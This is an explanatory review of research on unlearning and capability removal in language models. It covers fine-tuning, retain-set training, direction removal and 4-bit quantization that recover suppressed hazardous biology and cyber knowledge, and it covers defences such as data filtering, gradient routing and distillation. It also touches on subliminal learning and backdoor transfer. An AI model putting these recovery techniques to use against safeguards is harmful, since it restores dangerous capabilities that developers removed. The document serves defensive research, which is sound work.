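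A company that only needs to suppress a capability has simpler options than unlearning. It could filter questions and answers, which can't damage the model's neighbouring knowledge, and it could update the filter in an afternoon. A thief who copied the weights wouldn't get the filter, whereas unlearning would be part of the weights, but the thief could also reset neurons and remove directions to try to recover the capability.

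## Fine-tuning an unlearned model to see what comes back

Questions and probes can miss knowledge that a network stores but can't currently use. Further training is a more sensitive test because it can change any of the weights. If a small change would let the network output a hidden fact again, training has a good chance of finding that change, even if the tester doesn't know where the fact is stored or what is blocking it. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, which scrambles a layer's activations on hazardous text, although adversarial prompts can still extract the knowledge.

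Fine-tuning can also teach the model new information, which makes the results hard to interpret. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, which can make real forgetting look like suppression. Good tests therefore need held-out facts or a control model that never learned the material.

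### How lessons on one fact can restore another

A small linear model shows how training on some facts could bring back others that don't follow from them. It has three inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The first input is 1 for every question on the forgotten topic, the second is 1 only for question T, and the third is 1 only for question V. With weights of 0, 3 and −2, the model outputs 3 for T and −2 for V.

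Suppose unlearning changes only the first weight, from 0 to −5, which makes both answers wrong by 5. Training on T alone raises the first and second weights by 2.5 each, which corrects the answer to T. This also halves the error on V, because V uses the first weight too. Training on n questions like T, each with its own input, reverses n/(n + 1) of the change to the shared weight, so nine questions cut the error on V from 5 to 0.5. The training data doesn't include the answer to V, which is −2. Unlearning left that number in the third weight, and a model that had never learned V could not get it from the same training.

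If unlearning had overwritten the third weight instead, training on T would never restore it, because the third input is 0 in all of those questions.

Researchers knew of this effect long before large language models. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training a network on new, unrelated associations usually improves its imperfect recall of old ones. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that relearning some partly forgotten associations restores others because the network stores them across shared weights, and that this becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

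Fine-tuning can restore forgotten information even when the training text covers a different topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text about different entities in the same format as the forgotten text restored the forgotten information, but training on text about the same entities in a different format did not.

### Testing with independent facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal, under which the unlearned weights should have no mutual information with the forgotten fact. Suppose a model must forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, the model should still have ended up with the same weights after unlearning, apart from the randomness of training.

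To estimate this, the researchers choose facts that say almost nothing about one another and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four fifths of the facts, called T, and test it on the remaining fifth, called V. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major 20th-century events | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, split by subject so that T and V share little | Original training |
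| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

The researchers started with 3,260 WMDP questions, removed near-duplicates and questions that tested skills, and used the rest. V had 157 questions in each dataset.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. In the main results, the model could lose at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set during unlearning. The models unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method that suppressed the facts in only one format would not pass.

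The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The original model gets the same fine-tuning because training on multiple-choice questions might raise any model's score. The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the three datasets of facts from the original training.

The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 38%, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. A rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 57% after fine-tuning, regaining about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights.

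Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one experiment with RMU and the Years dataset, the researchers let accuracy on the retain set fall to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the unlearning had made the model much less useful without removing most of the facts it targeted.

To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model certain to contain some. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on those birthdays to 35%, compared with 82% on birthdays it was meant to keep. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83%.

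A low score would be weaker evidence that the facts were removed than a high score is that they remain. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on the facts in T might not recover those in V. The test also doesn't work for capabilities such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that don't help with one another. The 88% therefore applies to facts and doesn't show how much of a hacking skill would survive unlearning.

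### The birthdays that did not come back

In an early version of the paper, retraining restored the random birthdays too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they corrected the data, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain set and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

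A recovery rate below 35% means the unlearned models got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right, because the original model can't score more than 100%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. The margin of error is up to 5.5 percentage points, so the unlearned models may be no more accurate than this control. The two common unlearning methods used here seem to have removed nearly all the information about the birthdays.

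Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to reverse. The model may also store facts from its original training more redundantly, in several places. A historical date probably appeared in many documents and wordings during that training, whereas the model learned each birthday from a few similar sentences in a short period.

The birthdays' randomness could also matter. A model has to memorise each one separately, so there may be little shared machinery for training on T to repair. But the exact years of historical events are also hard to infer from one another, and those came back. The birthdays were both random and learned late, unlike the other facts, so it's unclear from the experiment which difference made them easier to remove.

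Either way, the exception suggests that unlearning methods may look more thorough on benchmarks such as TOFU than they would on knowledge from the original training, because these benchmarks also teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning.

### Recovery from the retain set alone

Fine-tuning on none of the forgotten material is an even stricter way to avoid teaching it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, using networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Retraining these networks from scratch takes little computing, so the researchers had the ideal control, a network that had never seen the forgotten images.

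The researchers chose 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes for the network to forget. A network can recognise a typical photograph of an aeroplane whether or not it trained on it, so accuracy on typical photographs would not show whether the network had forgotten them. The control classified a little under half of the atypical photographs correctly.

After unlearning, several networks also scored about 50% on the 500 forgotten images, which suggested that unlearning had worked. The researchers then trained these networks further on the retain set, which contained none of those images, and their accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The control stayed at about 50% after the same training.

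The control rules out the possibility that more training on the thousands of other aeroplanes in the retain set helped the networks recognise the unusual ones. It had the same training, and its accuracy on the unusual ones did not improve. The relevant difference was that the unlearned networks had once trained on the 500 images, so their extra accuracy must have come from traces of those images in their weights.

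The researchers found the same contrast when they took the 500 forgotten images from all ten classes instead of only aeroplanes, so the 100% score can't be explained by the network calling everything an aeroplane either. Recovery was somewhat weaker when they replaced the retain set with images the network had never seen, which suggests that familiar examples are better at restoring the old weights.

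Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, provide a similar control for language models, one trained on TOFU without the forget set. The scores below, for a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the forgotten answers a model can still produce:

| Model | After unlearning | After training on retain data | After training on forget data | After training on both |
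|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

The training data for the last two columns includes forgotten material, so the models could have learned some of it anew. The control shows that this effect was small, since its score rose by only 0.007 after training on both kinds of data, while the RMU model's rose by 0.637.

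These results also limit what we can conclude from the birthdays. The model learned about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning too, yet after gradient ascent, training on retain data alone restored part of what it had lost. Unlearning evidently can fail to remove a fact even when the model learned it late.

### Recovery by rounding

Unlearned knowledge can return without any training. Companies often shrink language models by *quantization*, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this can undo unlearning (*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, 2024, presented at ICLR in 2025). At full precision, models unlearned by methods that used a retain set kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after rounding to 4 bits, which allows 16 values.

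In one test, models had to forget the Harry Potter novels. The scores measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match. Both unlearning methods in the table also kept the model's predictions on retained text close to the original's:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 75.6 |
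| NPO | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Rounding adds no facts about Harry Potter, and it uses only the unlearned model's weights, so unlike resetting neurons to their old values, it can't copy anything back from the original. The text must therefore have been recoverable from the unlearned weights. The control's score didn't change, which confirms that rounding doesn't create such knowledge. But the size of the effect varied. For gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the score rose only from 0 to 17.9.

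Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by how little unlearning changes the weights. To protect other abilities, engineers use small training steps. Those in popular unlearning benchmarks are at most 1/30 of the peak size used to train Llama 3 8B. Rounding can then send the old and new versions of a weight to the same value:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1),

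where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the allowed values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of it survives. This fits the finding that 8-bit models behaved much like those at full precision.

Rounding doesn't restore the original model exactly, because some weights are near a boundary and round to a different value. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a change of 3 moves about one weight in eight across a boundary at 4 bits.

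Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking larger steps but updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For the NPO model, this lowered the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels from 70.9 to 16.1. But the model apparently still knew what was in them, because it scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, about the same as the original model's 36.8 at 4 bits and well above the 24.1 of the model trained without them. For the gradient ascent model, the method worked on both measures, but the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

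Siddiqui and colleagues found no such recovery in their image networks, where rounding the weights left accuracy on the forgotten images unchanged until the networks stopped working at around 8 bits. They suggest that unlearning changes each weight less in language models because those models have many more weights. The same image networks regained nearly all the forgotten labels when trained on the retain set, so resistance to rounding does not guarantee resistance to training.

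### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between each network's weights before and after unlearning. The methods that training reversed most easily had moved the weights least, so larger changes might last. The researchers also blended the old and new weights in different proportions. For vulnerable methods such as SCRUB, every blend still worked, but blends of the original network and the one retrained from scratch performed badly.

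They therefore proposed *weight-space regularization*, which moves the weights away from those of the original model while training on the retain set. One version changes the training objective to increase this distance directly. A simpler one adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. TAR, a method designed to withstand further training, gave no extra protection in these networks.

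The attack consisted of 10 passes through the retain set, with 0, 10 or 100 of the 500 forgotten images added. The defence is untested against attacks that use more passes or more of the forgotten images. Its drawback is that the networks that resisted best were also the least accurate on new images.

Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't show which weights moved. Adding enough noise to ruin a model would move its weights very far without removing anything in particular. In their language models, distance was a poor guide to how much knowledge came back. After they excluded broken models and those made with their own method, the rank correlation was −0.10, where −1 would mean that recovery always fell as distance grew. Their alternative score had a correlation of −0.74. This score is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.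 It is better at separating methods that edit selected weights from methods that change all of them than at ranking methods within either group.

The reasoning is the same as for the third weight in the small linear model. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it, so if an input is active on forgotten text but inactive on retained text, training on retained text can't change its weights. This protection weakens when the attacker also has some of the forgotten text, which activates those inputs again.

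Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a pruning method that sets weights to zero if they matter for the forget set but not much for the retain set. In the 1-billion-weight model, the score for producing forgotten answers started at 0.055 and rose to at most 0.104 across three kinds of further training, compared with 0.742 for RMU. But the pruned model scored only 0.384 on a measure of general usefulness, compared with 0.596 for the model never trained on the forget set.

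They also pruned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Pruning lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained text did not raise it again (41.7%). However, the model had kept just over half of its advantage over guessing after pruning. It also lost 12 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Aiming at the minor components

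In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues study how a model's activations vary when it reads the forget set. They vary mostly along a few directions, the *dominant components*, which reflect what many of the texts have in common. The activations vary only a little along each of the many remaining directions, the *minor components*, which reflect more of what is specific to one text.

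The researchers found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes activations along the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Changes along minor components were more durable. Their simplified theory predicts that the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

1 − e^(−cvt),

where v is the variance along the component, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of a change along a dominant component, it will reverse only about 2% of one along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

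Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective. Changing what the texts share then does little to improve the objective, so training mainly changes the remaining components.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with the split devised by Deeb and Roger. The attacker retrained each model on 80% of the forget set, with 100 passes for the WMDP questions and 30 for Years, and the researchers reported the highest accuracy on the other 20% after smoothing out short-term fluctuations. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after retraining:

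| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

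MLP Breaking makes the outputs of the neuron layers as different as possible from their old outputs. CIR filters common directions out of each weight update, and SAM searches for weights that can change slightly without undoing the unlearning.

MCU did little for RMU on the two WMDP datasets. Much of the resistance in the last row comes from combining MLP Breaking with CIR, and adding MCU lowers the accuracy after retraining by a further 3 to 9 percentage points. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity. These small differences are uncertain because the held-out parts had only about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so 3 points is roughly one question. Gains on Gemma and Qwen models make a real benefit more likely.

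Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to imitate the original's activations. Accuracy after this attack was 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They describe the attack as a strictly stronger threat, but on cybersecurity it recovered less accuracy than ordinary retraining did. They did not test MCU against rounding or adversarial prompts.

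Removal would produce scores this close to 25%. But Deeb and Roger's test might also give these scores if MCU had hidden each fact separately, which is a real possibility for a method that targets what is specific to each text. The formula predicts that retraining will reverse the changes, but slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining on related texts would not undo such specific changes, but their experiments can test only limited amounts of retraining.

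### When a higher score overstates recovery

Most of the recovery figures for WMDP come from multiple-choice questions, and a model can choose the right option without being able to explain why it is right. A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 tested for this in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. Removing a direction from the activations of two of these models raised their accuracy by 24 to 26 percentage points. The author then read the models' explanations for the answers that had changed. Only 40% of the explanations from one model and 47% from the other supported the right answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense, or had nothing to do with it.

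As a baseline, among questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the explanations supported the answer. Unlearning had evidently damaged the models' ability to explain even what they still knew. Compared with that baseline, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the recovered answers look genuine. The samples were small, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the recovery is real and that multiple-choice scores overstate it.

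The study also fine-tuned six unlearned models on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The RMU model's accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. After this training, a less formal check of explanations found a similar mix of sound and unsound ones.

The result is harder to interpret for a model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain set. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general knowledge score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the fine-tuning had restored general abilities as well. The mathematics could not have taught it biology, so any biology it used to reach 54.1% was already in its weights. Some of that may have been ordinary biology that it was supposed to keep, since general knowledge can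 help eliminate wrong options. To find out how much, the researcher would have needed a similar model that had never been trained on the hazardous material.

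## Keeping the material out of training

Few unlearning studies that use WMDP have a control model that never trained on the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models for *Deep Ignorance* to test whether a model that never learned about biological threats would resist retraining better than one that had unlearned them.

### Filtering biology out of the training text

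To build a blocklist, the researchers had a language model pick out key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget set. They then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. A strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

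Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to match the unfiltered baseline's token count.

Choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On these, the filtered models scored lower than the baseline but higher than models treated with Circuit Breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations on hazardous text. On a second test of 1,076 questions, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

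They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Another attack is better evidence about recovery because it used only general text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' scores did not change, but the Circuit Breaking models quickly regained theirs, so the knowledge must still have been in the Circuit Breaking models' weights.

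The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, but they expect good training text to be harder to get than extra compute. WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

One attempt to strengthen the filter failed. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false text still taught the models enough about the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

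### Documents that slip through

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and both mistakes do harm. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents in the data, it would miss two and remove about 125 harmless ones.

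*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents. The advantage grew with model size. But the paper warns that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

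In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the network learn the material but control which parts learn it. In ordinary training, each example sends a correction signal, the gradient, back through the whole network. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the example, so the example changes nothing where the mask is 0.

To remove a topic, the researchers add extra neurons to some layers, direct the weight updates from the topic's text to those neurons during training, and delete them afterwards. A little more training on other text then repairs some of the damage. They tried this on a small model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland.

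When the researchers labelled every forest story, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after accounting for the general damage gradient routing had caused. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing beat filtering, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. However, gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and this damage increased as the researchers routed more text.

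Routing can handle stories nobody labelled, which Cloud and colleagues explain by what they call *absorption*. Once the labelled stories have built useful forest features in the extra neurons, those features also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories. That leaves less error to correct, so training does less to teach the rest of the network about forests. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's running total, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position. A rival method gave forest stories their own module but switched it off for unlabelled ones. It failed whenever labels were missing, as expected if absorption is the explanation.

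The effect was smaller in a model with 700 million weights, in which the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. After the deletion, the repair and brief retraining on two hazardous documents, the model's loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. A rise of 0.18 makes the right token about 17% less probable on average, so the model had lost some of its ability to predict text on hazardous biology but kept much of it.

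### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a stricter version. They reserve some attention heads and neurons for the unwanted topic and sort the training text into three groups. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights. When the network trains on text labelled as safe, those weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

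One experiment measured how much still leaked into the other weights by training a model on English and Spanish stories and then removing its Spanish ability. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked. With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

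In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that had trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
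| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model relearned no faster than the filtered models, which serve as controls. It may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse in general, since its learning curve ended up close to that of an equally undertrained model from the first filter. Masking also took 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. These models were too small to answer WMDP's questions, so the evidence concerns how well they predict biology text, not what they could help someone do.

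Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a removable module each, so that a company could switch on different modules for different customers. Models with a module removed closely matched models trained on filtered data and resisted retraining about as well. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used. When some labels were missing, removing a module again removed far more of the capability than filtering did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to a model with 8 billion weights during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

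### A fresh network that learns from an unlearned one

All of these methods require a decision before the original training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a model that already has the unwanted capability. It uses *distillation*, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

Their first experiment shows why the student's starting point matters. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both languages. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The imitation training had evidently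 left the bilingual model's knowledge of Korean in its weights.

Developers rarely have such a teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. The teacher still contains the suppressed knowledge, but the student starts with random weights and trains only on the teacher's outputs. Students relearned that knowledge far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

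The result depends on how good the teacher is. In a test on arithmetic, one unlearned teacher got 80% of additions and subtractions right and 1.3% of the forbidden multiplications and divisions. A teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

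starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights.

When α is 0, the result is the unlearned model, and when α and β are both 1, it is a new network. Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took longer. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, but used 60% to 80% as much computing and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

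The gain was less clear for WMDP and a model with 2 billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by nearly 5 percentage points, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data.

### What the remaining documents imply

Even a perfect filter leaves text that overlaps with what it removed. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training. It had learned much of what it needed from the other stories. General skill at predicting stories is easy to learn from other text, but a specific fact may not be.

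*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can infer a fact that no document states. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on distances and directions between known cities and an unknown place with a label such as "City 50337". One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which point is correct. The distances identify the city as Paris only when combined across documents.

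The researchers used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. They left out reference cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city and added noise to the distances. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also choose a typical food of the hidden city's country from a list that included neighbouring countries' dishes.

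The models probably worked out the city during training rather than recalling the distances and combining them when asked. A model without this training essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in its prompt.

In another task, each training example reveals little on its own, as with the weak proxies for sex. The researchers trained the models on individual tosses of biased coins, then tested whether the models could tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' answers were often wrong in absolute terms, but they leaned the right way in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 with GPT-4.

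These datasets consisted almost entirely of hints, whereas hints about a real hazard would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The researchers thought in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge from scattered hints. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and both models are now far behind the best. More recent experiments have found other surprising inferences. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

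*Deep Ignorance* provides evidence on the other side. The filtered models read hundreds of billions of tokens, which must have included plenty of ordinary science, and still did no better than chance on the stricter test of hazardous biology. For models of that size, the remaining text was a poor substitute for what the filter had removed. A larger model might learn more from the same text.

### Why exact unlearning leaves implications in place

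*Exact unlearning* produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the deleted records. SISA achieves this with less computation than full retraining. It trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, so a developer can discard only the model trained on a deleted record.

Let S be the deleted records, K the records that remain, and R the retrained model. R depends only on K and on chance, so

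I(R; S | K) = 0.

In words, someone who already has the remaining records learns nothing more about the deleted ones from the model. For any fact F, though, the corresponding limit is

I(R; F) ≤ I(K; F),

and this is zero only if the remaining records reveal nothing about F. Suppose a woman asks a hospital to delete her record, which shows an inherited disease, while the records of her mother and two brothers stay. A retrained model could still infer that she is at high risk, just as the bank's model could infer sex from other columns. The hospital has honoured her request in full, because the guarantee covers the influence of her record and not what her relatives' records imply.

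In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this guarantee works better for protecting privacy than for controlling dangerous knowledge. They imagine a model that must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Exact unlearning can remove the concept of a tiger, but "cat", "big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for permitted subjects such as cats and zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

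O'Brien and colleagues tested what Shumailov and colleagues had only argued. They wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats based on the abstracts of research papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to the filter prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried.

Answering from a document in the prompt is different from recovery, because the weights need not contain the knowledge. The user must also find the right document first, and could then simply read it, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The risk is greater when a model can combine several documents that the user would not understand. Their questions did not test this, because each was based on one abstract.

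### Traits that pass through filtered data

In the experiments described so far, a person could see how the remaining data related to the missing material. In 2025 Alex Cloud, who had also led the work on gradient routing, and other researchers reported *subliminal learning*, a case in which nobody could see the connection.

In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The filter removed 23% to 38% of the data in the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researcher then fine-tunes a student on the remaining lists, and the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

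The original explanation was that teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

step = η JᵀJΔ, so Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0,

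where η sets the size of the step. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers, and usually moves some way towards it. This tends to bring the trait along, although it doesn't guarantee it. If the student had started from different weights, most of the difference in outputs would reflect the different starting points, and the argument would fail.

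A shared origin now looks helpful but not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models. They compared students with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
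|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. Every row shows some transfer, and the researchers' statistical tests rule out chance, but the transfer was usually very weak without a shared origin.

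Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. In the Pythia models, the scrambled lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. The frequencies were thus a proxy for the preference, and a search for words about animals would not find them. In another family of models, the scrambled lists produced only 5% to 36% of the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect.

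Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but only 13% of the time when the test used none. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

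Most of these experiments transfer a simple preference, such as a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors and some capabilities have also passed between models, but its example of a capability is predicting the outputs of a random network. None of these experiments transferred a laboratory procedure through lists of numbers, which would require far more information than transferring a preference.

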